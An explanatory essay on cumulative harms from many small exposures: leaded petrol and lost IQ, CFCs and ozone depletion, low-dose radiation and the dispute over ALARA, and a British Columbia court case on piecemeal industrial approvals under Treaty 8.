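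The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in the 1980s that a small risk to a very large number of people can cause more harm than a large risk to a few, so treating the worst cases may leave most of the harm in place. He also pointed out that comparing individuals will not reveal the cause of a disease if everyone is equally exposed to that cause, as was nearly the case in Kehoe's studies.

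American figures for lead illustrate Rose's argument. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or 2.6 per person. About 4.7 million of them had childhood blood lead levels of 30 µg/dL or more and lost an average of 7.4 points each. Together they lost 35 million points, so protecting them completely would have prevented only about 4% of the total loss.

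The losses were uneven. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost 5.9 IQ points on average. In the late 1970s, Black children aged three to five had average blood lead of 20.8 µg/dL, compared with 14.9 for White children.

The total of 824 million includes losses from lead in paint and pipes as well as petrol. It is also less precise than it looks, because no national blood tests existed before 1976 and McFarland and colleagues had to estimate earlier exposure from petrol sales. They took the IQ effect from the 2005 analysis. Scaling their total to the lower of the two newer estimates instead gives roughly 700 million points, with a range from about 320 million to 1.1 billion.

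### Counting deaths from heart disease

Lead also raises blood pressure and damages the heart and blood vessels, and estimates of the resulting deaths vary even more. For 2019, the Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 850,000 deaths to high blood pressure caused by lead. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana included other ways lead causes heart disease and estimated 5.5 million deaths for the same year, according to Pure Earth's *Summary of Findings* (2023). They also estimated that children under five had lost 765 million IQ points worldwide, and put the total cost of lead at $6 trillion. MDedge's *Lead Exposure Still Global Health Burden* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $9 trillion for that cost and notes that many countries have no blood lead measurements.

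The Global Burden of Disease team has since moved much closer to the higher figure. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Lead exposure a far bigger risk to heart health than realised*, reports its new estimate of 3.5 million deaths in 2023, almost 6% of all deaths. The estimate rose from 850,000 mainly because of a new view of how lead kills, rather than a sudden rise in poisoning. These totals cover all sources of lead, and no one has reliably separated out petrol's share. Before this revision, researchers who had studied lead for decades disagreed by a factor of six about how many people it killed in a single year.

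### How the phase-out happened

In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters to meet clean-air rules. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so these cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of lead's effects on children. Officials at the EPA wanted a separate health rule in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. They issued one in 1973, six years before Needleman's study of teeth, and Ethyl sued.

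An appeals court upheld the EPA's rule in 1976. It held that the EPA could act before harm occurred, and could consider the "cumulative impact" of lead from petrol and other sources. This reversed Kehoe's rule, since the EPA no longer had to wait for proof of harm or show that petrol was dangerous by itself.

Blood lead fell quickly as countries cut the lead in petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in American petrol dropped by 50%, and average blood lead dropped by 37%. Nearly all American children born in the late 1970s had blood lead above 5 µg/dL in early childhood, compared with 1.4% of those born between 2011 and 2015. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of Shanghai children above 10 µg/dL fell from 57.8% in 1997, when the city began removing lead from petrol, to 25.7% a year later. Algeria, the last country to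 sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Lead leaves the blood within months but stays in bone for decades and in soil for even longer. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. Battery recycling and paint also still poison children, and the United Nations Children's Fund estimated in 2020 that 800 million children had high levels of lead. The United States now uses a blood lead level of 3.5 µg/dL to identify the most exposed 2.5% of young children. This threshold is more than 200 times the pre-industrial level of 0.016 µg/dL given in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, and it is not a safe level.

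### Whose survival counts

Leaded petrol proved survivable for society. People noticed the harm and stopped it after 50 to 100 years, and later generations had much less lead in their blood. But the damage to the brains of the children who breathed the lead was mostly permanent. McFarland and colleagues expect the total American loss to fall to 709 million IQ points by 2030, but only because many of those harmed will have died.

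Society's ability to recover should be treated as a minimum requirement, alongside a separate limit on the total permanent loss to individuals. If recovery were the only criterion, almost any injury to one generation would be acceptable as long as the next was spared. But a limit of zero on individual loss would rule out cars altogether, even without lead, because crashes kill people every day. In 1925 nobody could have calculated the total loss from lead, but officials could have limited sales until independent researchers had compared exposed children with a truly unexposed group.

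The date of the judgement matters too. In 1950 the companies selling leaded petrol controlled nearly all the research on it. The United States would have failed the test then, and its later success owed a good deal to a geochemist who happened to find lead contaminating his samples and to the introduction of catalytic converters, which lead damages.

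## Ozone-depleting gases and damage that continues after emissions stop

Thomas Midgley, who discovered the lead additive, also led the team at General Motors that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s. Refrigerators at the time used gases that could burn, corrode metal or poison people, and CFCs seemed to be a safe replacement. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans. By 1968 companies were selling 2.3 billion CFC-powered cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. If each can held 100 grams of propellant, they released 230,000 tonnes of gas a year. A single can accounted for less than a billionth of that total, so a regulator who tested the cans one at a time would have approved them all.

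Ozone-depleting gases damage the ozone layer, which lies high in the atmosphere and absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. With less ozone, more of that light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

### From a spray can to the stratosphere

CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, and rain doesn't wash them out of the air. Winds mix them through the lower atmosphere and, over several years, carry them up into the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres above most of the world. There, ultraviolet light breaks the molecules apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

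$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$
$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

The second step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can react with ozone again. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that does not destroy ozone.

CFCs last a long time in the atmosphere because they react with few other substances. Their average lifetime is about 50 years for CFC-11, used in foam, and about 100 years for CFC-12, used in refrigerators. Only about 1% of the CFC-12 in the air breaks down each year, so steady emissions would eventually build up a stock about 100 times as large as one year's emissions.

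### A warning, and a ban on one product

In 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, predicted from the chemistry that CFCs would destroy ozone, before anyone had measured a loss. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans by the end of the 1970s, which slowed the growth in emissions. But the bans did not limit total production, which was rising again by 1980 as manufacturers used more CFCs in refrigeration and foam, according to Newman, Oman and colleagues (2008), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*.

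The scientific case for going further also seemed to be weakening. In 1979 the US National Research Council estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 a better understanding of the chemistry had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%.

### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third compared with earlier decades. They had measured it from the ground, although a NASA satellite had been passing over Antarctica since 1978. A blog post from AGU (2009) gives the popular explanation that instruments had already detected the hole but scientists dismissed the readings as bad data. NASA scientists later said that their software had flagged very low readings as probable errors without deleting them, and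 that the team was still checking them when the British paper appeared. In both accounts, the satellite had recorded the hole, but an assumption about which values were plausible delayed its discovery.

Forecasters had missed the hole because they considered only reactions between gases. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in two compounds, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do not attack ozone. During the Antarctic winter, as the UN's Ozone Secretariat explains, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air that becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two compounds react with each other:

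$$\mathrm{HCl + ClONO_2 \rightarrow Cl_2 + HNO_3}$$

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) does not harm ozone during the winter. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms, which destroy ozone within weeks.

*Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* describes the ozone hole as a threshold that the world crossed suddenly in the early 1980s, which is fair for Antarctica but not for the whole planet. In the computer model that Newman and colleagues used, average global ozone falls roughly in proportion to the chlorine in the stratosphere. Abrupt losses are regional and depend on temperature as well as chlorine, so a limit on the global average can miss them. One proposed limit allows a global ozone loss of up to 5%, and the world is now within it even though a hole still opens over Antarctica every year.

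### What continued growth would have done

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and production of ozone-depleting gases grew by 3% a year. Compared with 1980, the simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The growth rate was cautious, since CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year before 1974.

In the 2008 draft, average global ozone drops shortly before 2040 below the level that scientists use to mark the edge of the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2065, the midday summer sun in a city such as Washington burns fair skin in about 5 minutes instead of 15, and DNA-damaging ultraviolet light has increased by about 650%.

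In the model, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere declines only slowly until the early 2050s, then falls almost to zero by 2058. Stronger upward winds gradually cool the air until it is cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Because ozone warms the air by absorbing sunlight, losing it cools the air further, which speeds up the loss. Someone who had measured tropical ozone for nearly 80 years would have had little reason to expect the collapse.

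The simulation assumes that people would have kept increasing production through decades of worsening sunburn, so it does not predict what would have happened without a treaty. It also leaves out some effects, such as stronger winds in the stratosphere breaking CFCs down sooner. A simpler model gave similar losses, so the broad result does not depend on one model. People would surely have stopped before 2065, but the damage would have continued long afterwards.

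### How long the damage lasts

Newman and colleagues combine chlorine and bromine, which both destroy ozone, into one measure. The natural level is about 1.2 parts per billion. Human emissions had raised the total to about 4.3 by 2002, and in their real-world scenario it falls to 2.8 by 2050. The excess over the natural level therefore falls by about half, from 3.1 to 1.6, in roughly 50 years.

Suppose, for illustration, that an ozone hole forms whenever the excess is above 1.5. If the excess is $E$ when it starts to fall and it halves every 50 years, the hole will keep returning for another

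$$50 \times \log_2(E/1.5)$$

years.

| Excess when the decline starts (parts per billion) | Years until the hole stops forming |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 21 |
| 3.1 (the real peak, about 2002) | 52 |
| 10.3 (the unregulated world in 2020) | 139 |
| 28.4 (the unregulated world in 2050) | 212 |

The last two figures are probably too high, because CFCs would break down faster in that world. But in the simulation the excess doubles about every 20 years between 2020 and 2050, and each doubling takes 50 years to undo. Waiting 20 years to act would therefore make the hole close about 70 years later.

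To be rid of the hole by a given date, people have to start reducing the stock of ozone-depleting gases early enough for it to fall by then. Preventing the hole would have required them to act before it appeared, with enough time to agree on rules, replace equipment and wait for gas already in the lower atmosphere to finish rising. The stock in the stratosphere peaked about 28 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and the hole was reported in the scientific literature 11 years after the warning, in 1985. Without the warning, governments would have started in 1985 with no theory of what was destroying the ozone, no experience of restricting CFCs and probably a larger stock.

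### A treaty that governments could tighten

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while research aircraft were still collecting the evidence that tied the ozone hole to chlorine. Like the American court that upheld the rule on leaded petrol, they did not wait for final proof. The treaty limited each country's total production and consumption of CFCs, whatever people used them for.

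The first version only required industrial countries to halve these totals by the end of the twentieth century, which was far too little. If people halve the yearly additions to the slow-clearing lake after ten years, when the stock is 9.6 units, the stock will still climb to 50. Governments revised the treaty several times and turned the cut into a complete phase-out. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) report in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that governments had ended 98% of the consumption of the chemicals it covered by 2009. They estimate that by the end of this century the treaty will have prevented more than 250 million cases of skin cancer and almost 50 million cases of cataracts.

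Solomon and colleagues attribute this success mainly to the treaty's flexibility, but also mention the manageable number of sources, the profitable substitutes that industry developed and the money that richer countries gave poorer ones. We can't tell from one successful treaty which of these mattered most. Nitrous oxide offers a partial comparison because it is now the most important ozone-depleting gas that people emit, and the treaty does not control it. Two-thirds of human emissions of nitrous oxide come from agriculture, and governments have been unwilling to act partly because they fear higher food prices. They had the same treaty and the same scientists to draw on, so flexibility was not enough when the sources were millions of farms.

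Luck also helped, since the first severe damage appeared over Antarctica, where almost no one lives. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that the chemical industry might have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. A bromine atom destroys ozone about 50 times as effectively as a chlorine atom, and Crutzen thought these compounds could have caused an ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s.

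### Illegal production and legal leaks

Countries report their own production under the treaty, and by 2010 they were reporting almost no production of CFC-11. In 2018, scientists who measured the gas in the air found that emissions had been rising since about 2012. They put the increase at roughly 15,000 tonnes a year and concluded that someone must be making CFC-11 in breach of the treaty. Researchers later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

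The feedback delay of about six years was short compared with the gas's 50-year lifetime, so the damage was small. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimated that ten years of such production for foam would delay the end of the ozone hole by a few years. Continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would delay it by well over a decade. Some of the illegal gas is probably still inside foam in buildings and will leak out later.

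Legal sources may matter as much as illegal ones. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators expected the factories to contain or destroy them. According to Solomon and colleagues, industrial processes release about 15,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride each year, along with about 7,000 tonnes of CFC-113 and a close relative. Together, these emissions outweigh the illegal increase in CFC-11. The treaty also controls production rather than emissions, so it does not cover gas leaking from old refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. These leaks could delay ozone recovery by up to six years.

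### Watching a slow recovery

If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 international assessment, as reported in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by WMO, the UN's weather agency. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

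Very little can be inferred about this trend from a single year. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and said recovery was still on track for later this century. With as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000, the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

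Scientists need decades of consistent measurements to separate such a trend from the weather. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. In 2020, Solomon and colleagues proposed that the treaty require regular monitoring, which until then had depended on individual governments and scientists. Without regular monitoring, another illegal producer could operate for much longer than the last one.

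### Carbon dioxide as a harder case

Carbon dioxide is as easy to measure as CFC-11, and scientists warned about it early, but it comes from engines, furnaces and power stations all over the world, which take much longer to replace than the gas in a spray can. It also stays in the air longer than CFC-11, with part of every tonne remaining for thousands of years. Warming therefore depends roughly on the total that people have ever emitted, and the cumulative limit is expressed as a remaining carbon budget. The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, estimated in November 2025 that the world could emit another 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, about four years of emissions at the 2025 rate, and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the ozone treaty has helped the climate considerably. Solomon and colleagues report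 that by 2010 it was avoiding the equivalent of 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with the 2 billion that the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time, aimed to avoid. Countries now set their own targets for carbon dioxide, and nobody has the authority to refuse further emissions when the budget runs out.

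## Low-dose radiation and the dispute over adding up tiny risks

A carbon budget makes sense because every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming that scientists can measure. Radiation is different because nobody knows whether the smallest doses do any harm. If they are harmless, a regulator who adds them up is counting deaths that will never happen, and may block something useful to prevent them.

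The gray (Gy) measures the energy radiation deposits in the body, in joules per kilogram of tissue. The sievert (Sv) adjusts that figure for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. For gamma rays over the whole body, a dose has about the same value in grays and sieverts. Everyday doses are usually given in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. Natural sources such as radon gas and cosmic rays give people about 2.4 mSv a year on average, and a CT scan of the abdomen gives roughly 10 mSv.

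A dose of several sieverts at once kills so many cells that people fall ill within hours or days. These effects do not occur below a threshold dose. For cancer, a higher dose makes the disease more likely but not more severe. The linear no-threshold (LNT) model assumes that this likelihood rises in proportion to the dose, starting from zero dose. At the commonly used rate of 5% per sievert, a dose of 10 mSv adds a one in 2,000 chance of dying from cancer.

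If risk rises in a straight line with dose, unlike the curve for lead, dividing a dose among more people does not change the expected number of deaths. Exposing one person to 1 sievert adds 0.05 expected deaths, and so does exposing 1,000 people to 1 mSv each. Adding up doses across a population therefore makes sense if the straight-line model is right.

### Two rules for each exposure and a cap on the total

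The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent body whose advice shapes the law in most countries. It uses the linear model as a cautious basis for three principles:

- *Justification:* any decision that exposes people to radiation must do more good than harm.
- *Optimisation:* doses must be as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), taking economic and social costs into account.
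- *Limitation:* workers may receive at most 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. Members of the public may receive 1 mSv a year. Natural radiation and patients' own medical treatment do not count.

Justification and optimisation apply to each decision, while the dose limits apply to each person's cumulative dose. The system needs both because the limits are not low enough to make the risk negligible. The limits also reset every year, much as Apple's privacy budget reset every day. Someone who received 20 mSv every year for 45 years would accumulate 900 mSv, which on the linear model means a 4.5% chance of dying from cancer caused by the radiation.

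The cap works best for workers, who wear badges that record their doses. In the United States, an employer has to deduct any dose a worker received in another job that year from the worker's annual limit. Members of the public don't wear badges, so regulators estimate their doses from each source. The American limit of 1 mSv for the public applies to each licensed operation separately, so someone living near two sites could receive almost 2 mSv without either site breaking the rule.

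### What nuclear workers' records show

The 5% figure comes mainly from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, most of whom received their dose in an instant, whereas nuclear workers receive theirs slowly. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reported the latest results of INWORKS, which combines the records of 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States. By the end of the study, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers (a category that excludes leukaemia and similar diseases). The researchers compared workers of the same country, sex, age and social class, and left out doses from the most recent ten years because cancer takes time to develop.

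The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray. The average worker had accumulated about 18 milligrays (mGy), enough to raise the rate by about 1%, which would account for very roughly 260 of the 28,089 deaths. Chance alone would change a total of that size by about 170, so the researchers could not have detected the effect from the number of deaths alone. They found it because they knew each worker's dose and could check whether death rates rose with it.

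They also repeated the analysis using only the lower part of the dose range:

| Career dose | Rise in solid cancer deaths per gray (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| All doses | 52% (27% to 77%) |
| 0–100 mGy | 112% (45% to 180%) |
| 0–50 mGy | 138% (20% to 260%) |
| 0–20 mGy | 130% (−133% to 406%) |

The effect per gray roughly doubled at low doses, whereas critics of the linear model would expect it to shrink. Below 20 mGy, however, the data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to a large harm.

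The study had no information on who smoked. Leaving out lung cancer lowered the estimate slightly, to 46% per gray, which suggests that smoking does not explain the result. The researchers also checked chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low-dose radiation is not known to cause. It rose by 12% per gray, but the interval ran from −43% to 68%, so this check provides little evidence either way.

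The INWORKS estimate was 20% per gray for workers hired before 1958 and 144% for those hired from 1965 onwards. The later figure may be closer to the truth because early badges were less accurate, but such a large gap within one study is a reason not to rely heavily on the average. A study of workers at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium complex, found an effect three to four times smaller than INWORKS did. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) found a 28% rise per sievert among 167,003 British workers, many of whom are also in INWORKS. All these studies suggest that doses received slowly do some harm, but their estimates of how much differ.

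### Repair and thresholds

Every cell repairs thousands of small injuries to its DNA each day, most of them caused by its own chemistry. Critics of the linear model argue that a few more from radiation should make no difference. Its defenders reply that radiation is more likely than the cell's chemistry to break both strands of DNA close together, and cells repair those breaks less reliably.

Even if cells repair most radiation damage, the risk can remain proportional to the dose, with no threshold below which it is zero. Gamma rays damage cells along narrow tracks, and at doses well below 1 mGy most cells are crossed by one track or none. Halving the dose then halves the number of damaged cells, but the damage in each is just as severe. If cells repair 99% of the damage, the risk is a hundredth of what it would be without repair, but it is still proportional to the dose. A true threshold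 requires repair to be perfect at low doses, or a single track to be harmless. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judged this unlikely in 2012. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv.

A threshold, if there is one, could apply to a person's lifetime dose or to the rate at which damage occurs. If it applies to lifetime dose and lies at 10 mSv, natural radiation takes most children past it before they are five, and every later dose adds risk. Small doses are harmless only if the threshold applies to the rate, so that cells completely clear one day's damage before the next day's occurs. INWORKS is evidence against complete clearance at the rates nuclear workers experienced, because their cancer deaths rose with the total dose they received over their careers.

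Some scientists go further and argue that small doses improve health by stimulating the body's defences, an idea called hormesis. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes studies that found less cancer in places with more natural radiation. But many of those places are at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. In Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for its radon, an early report found unusually low cancer mortality. A later one grouped the inhabitants by the radon level in their homes and found no difference between the groups. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the linear model, partly because of hormesis, and to let workers and the public receive 100 mSv a year. It refused in 2021 because the evidence was not compelling and no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

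The evidence favours a nearly linear relation between dose and cancer risk down to a few tens of millisieverts. Below that, counting cancers will probably never settle the dispute. On the linear model, an extra dose of $d$ sieverts to each of $n$ people adds $0.05\,dn$ cancer deaths. But about 20% of Americans die of solid cancer anyway, so if researchers compare the exposed people with an unexposed group of the same size, chance alone typically makes the two totals differ by about $\sqrt{0.32\,n}$. For the extra deaths to be twice that, each group has to contain about $512/d^2$ people.

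| Extra dose per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 100 mSv | 51,000 |
| 10 mSv | 5 million |
| 1 mSv | 510 million |
| 0.01 mSv | 5 trillion |

### Five deaths among ten million people

Suppose a factory's releases give 10 million people 0.01 mSv each, about as much as they receive from nature in a day and a half. The collective dose is the sum of everyone's doses, measured in person-sieverts:

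$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001\ \text{Sv} = 100\ \text{person-sieverts}.$$

At a 5% risk of death per sievert, the model predicts five deaths, an added risk of one in two million for each person. About two million of these people would die of solid cancer anyway.

In its 2007 recommendations the ICRP advised against calculating deaths from trivial doses to large populations. The calculation assumes that risk stays proportional to dose even at doses 10,000 times smaller than the 100 mSv or so at which the evidence is firm. If the dose rate is below a threshold for harm, the true number of deaths is zero. If each gray raises the rate of death from solid cancer by 52%, as INWORKS estimated, and 20% of people die of solid cancer anyway, the number is closer to ten. A single total also leaves out who receives the dose and when, which matters if a release will go on exposing people for thousands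 of years. And a headline announcing five deaths sounds like a forecast about real people, although by the same arithmetic each year of natural radiation kills 1,200 of the 10 million. The ICRP still recommends collective dose for comparing ways of doing the same job, such as two plans for repairing a reactor.

These are good reasons to distrust the figure of five, but leaving such doses out treats it as zero. International standards let regulators exempt sources that give nobody more than about 0.01 mSv a year. A hundred exempt sources could together give one person 1 mSv, the entire annual limit. A cap on each person's dose can prevent that if someone adds up the sources, but it cannot limit the total harm from one source that reaches many people. A release that gave 0.01 mSv to each of eight billion people would use only 1% of each person's annual limit, but the linear model would predict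 4,000 deaths.

The better course is to calculate the collective dose, report the deaths as a range that includes zero, and compare that range with the benefits and the cost of reducing the dose. American regulators already do something similar when they put a dollar value on avoiding radiation dose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses $5,200 per person-rem, or $520,000 per person-sievert, according to the American Institute of Physics. At that price, it would be worth spending up to $52 million to prevent the factory's 100 person-sieverts, or $10.4 million for each predicted death.

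### Parfit's torturers and Quinn's self-torturer

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because of its effects even if nobody could notice them. He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases the current through every victim by too little for any of them to feel. When all the torturers have pressed their buttons, the victims are in severe pain. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly because together they inflict great suffering.

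This does not settle the dispute over radiation, because Parfit's victims are certainly in pain, while the five deaths may not happen. But if the linear model is correct, the case for adding up is stronger than in Parfit's example, because five people lose years of life and the rest of the 10 million lose nothing, rather than everyone being made slightly worse off.

Warren Quinn described a related puzzle in 1990, in which one person makes all the decisions. The "self-torturer" wears a device that passes a current through the body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Nobody can feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week the self-torturer may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but may never move down. Each step seems worth taking, since it brings money and no noticeable increase in pain. But at the highest settings the pain is so bad that the self-torturer would gladly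 give back all the money to return to zero. Quinn argued that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stop there, even though one more step will still look attractive.

Dose limits follow similar reasoning. A limit of 20 mSv is useful because it stops the employer from deciding anew each time how much exposure is acceptable, even though nothing special happens to the body at that dose.

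Safety spending can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Each extra layer of shielding costs little and removes a little dose, but a plant that always adds the next layer may end up with more protection than anyone would have chosen at the start. The NRC describes a similar problem, complaining that plants and inspectors have often applied ALARA "without a reasonable stopping point". It found that plants generally spend much more to avoid each unit of dose than the NRC's own price would justify. A rule requiring plants to reduce doses only where that costs less than the official price would have a clear end point and still count every dose.

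### The American attempt to drop ALARA

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The order claimed the model lacked a "sound scientific basis" and told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead. In January 2026 the Department of Energy removed ALARA from its own radiation rules without adopting a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

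The NRC published its proposal in July 2026. It kept the linear model because it found no alternative that was ready for use and had scientific consensus. It also rejected a pass-or-fail system, in which a licensee would only need to show that doses were below a limit, because no one has established a safe threshold for cancer. But it proposed to replace ALARA in its regulations with a "graded approach", under which protective measures become stricter as doses approach the legal limits.

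NRC chairman Nieh argued in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* that this replaces an open-ended demand for lower doses with requirements that engineers can design for. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objected that the NRC had confirmed the science behind ALARA while abandoning the principle. The objection is largely right. By the NRC's own definition, the graded approach exists to keep doses from exceeding the limits, but under the linear model, reducing doses already within the limits also saves lives. The NRC has a fair point that "reasonable" is vague, but the vagueness is a reason to define the word.

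Losing ALARA would also matter more in the United States than elsewhere, because the American limit for workers is 50 mSv every year. The NRC declined to adopt the ICRP's lower average in 1991, and its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to work towards a lower limit in 2012. A worker exposed at the American limit for 45 years would receive 2,250 mSv and, on the linear model, have an 11% chance of death from cancer. Few workers are likely to come near that dose. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the NRC expects its remaining standards and industry practice to keep exposures low. Existing plants could also keep their current programmes. The proposal would leave the standard limits unchanged, but it would let operators apply for higher public limits in particular cases and let some workers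 exceed the annual limit if they stay within a multi-year cap.

The order set a November 23, 2026 deadline for the final rules. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that the NRC was on course to meet it. In late July, the NRC still expected to finish the radiation rule "in the coming months".

The savings that the NRC could quantify are modest, at about $10.5 million a year for industry and regulators together in its draft analysis. That estimate leaves out other benefits, such as any reactors that companies might build sooner. At $520,000 per person-sievert, an increase in collective dose of about 20 person-sieverts a year across all licensees would cancel the savings. The linear model, which the NRC chose to keep, predicts one death from that dose.

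## Industrial projects approved one at a time in British Columbia

Logging, wells and roads changed the land in northeastern British Columbia so much that the changes show in satellite photographs. The dispute was about how much change was too much. Justice Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia had to decide in *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021) whether decades of separate approvals had together broken a promise to the Blueberry River First Nations. Earlier Canadian cases of this kind had each challenged a single permit, law or regulation.

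Kahn and Odum described a "tyranny of small decisions" in which nobody was responsible for the combined effect. In British Columbia, however, one provincial government authorised the projects, so it could have added up their effects and set a limit.

### A right with an open-ended exception

Blueberry's members are mainly of Dane-zaa ancestry. Their ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900, a year after the Crown and several Indigenous peoples first signed it. The treaty gave them the right to hunt, trap and fish throughout the treaty area, except on land "taken up from time to time for settlement, mining, lumbering, trading or other purposes". The Crown's negotiators also promised orally that people would be as free to hunt and fish after the treaty as if they had never signed it.

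The treaty's text set no limit on how much land the government could take up. A single well or clearcut could easily fall within the exception, but enough of them could leave nowhere to hunt. Hamilton and Ettinger describe this process in the title of their commentary, *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8* (2021).

The territory in the case covers about 38,000 square kilometres, larger than Belgium, and lies over a major gas field. Blueberry sued in March 2015. That June it asked the court to stop the province from selling licences to log 17 square kilometres, or about 0.04% of the territory. The judge refused, partly because handling the dispute project by project would not serve the public interest, and suggested that Blueberry might ask for a wider halt. Blueberry did so in 2016. Burke accepted that the harm was irreparable but refused that request too,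 finding that the balance of convenience favoured the province until the trial. The province therefore kept approving projects while the court considered whether it had already approved too many.

### Thirteen per cent or seventy-three

Industry and farming had directly altered 13% of the territory by January 2016, but 73% of it lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance. The second figure is much larger because roads, pipelines and seismic lines (strips cleared to search for oil and gas) are long and thin. A kilometre of road 10 metres wide clears one hectare but puts about 51 hectares within 250 metres of a disturbance. The share within 250 metres was 85% in 2018, according to data from a joint project between the province and First Nations. Some of that increase came from counting trails and other features that the earlier figure left out.

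The province objected that these numbers exaggerated the damage because some of the data recorded permits rather than finished projects, a quiet pipeline disturbs animals less than a busy road, and people can still hunt in a clearcut. Burke accepted that effects vary but found the buffers reasonable, since Environment Canada and the province itself had used 500-metre buffers when planning for caribou. The 73% figure is best read as a measure of how hard it had become to get away from industry, not of how much wildlife was lost.

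The evidence on caribou was stronger. Environment Canada's recovery plan aims to keep disturbance below 35% of a herd's range, which gives the herd about a 60% chance of sustaining itself. A wildlife expert for Blueberry, Dr. McNay, calculated that 87% of the Chinchaga herd's range was disturbed, and 93% of the part inside Blueberry's territory. Scientists estimated that the herd had 483 caribou in 2004 and 250 in 2010. A 2016 survey found 194, though it counted only the animals that observers saw.

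The province blamed wolves for caribou deaths, but Burke concluded that this explanation covered only the immediate cause. Logging and clearing produce young growth that attracts moose and deer, wolves follow them, and roads and seismic lines make it easier for wolves to reach caribou. Moose had also declined in the centre of the territory, probably because of industrial disturbance. The evidence on marten and fisher, two small animals that people trap for fur, was much weaker.

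Seven members of Blueberry testified. Wayne Yahey said he had returned to his family's trapline, the area where they trapped, and found almost all of it clearcut. He also said company road monitors had turned back elders who had no two-way radio. Georgina Yahey said the radios cost $500 to $1,000 and that a logging truck had once forced her off the road. Others spoke of creeks they no longer drank from and the smell of sour gas.

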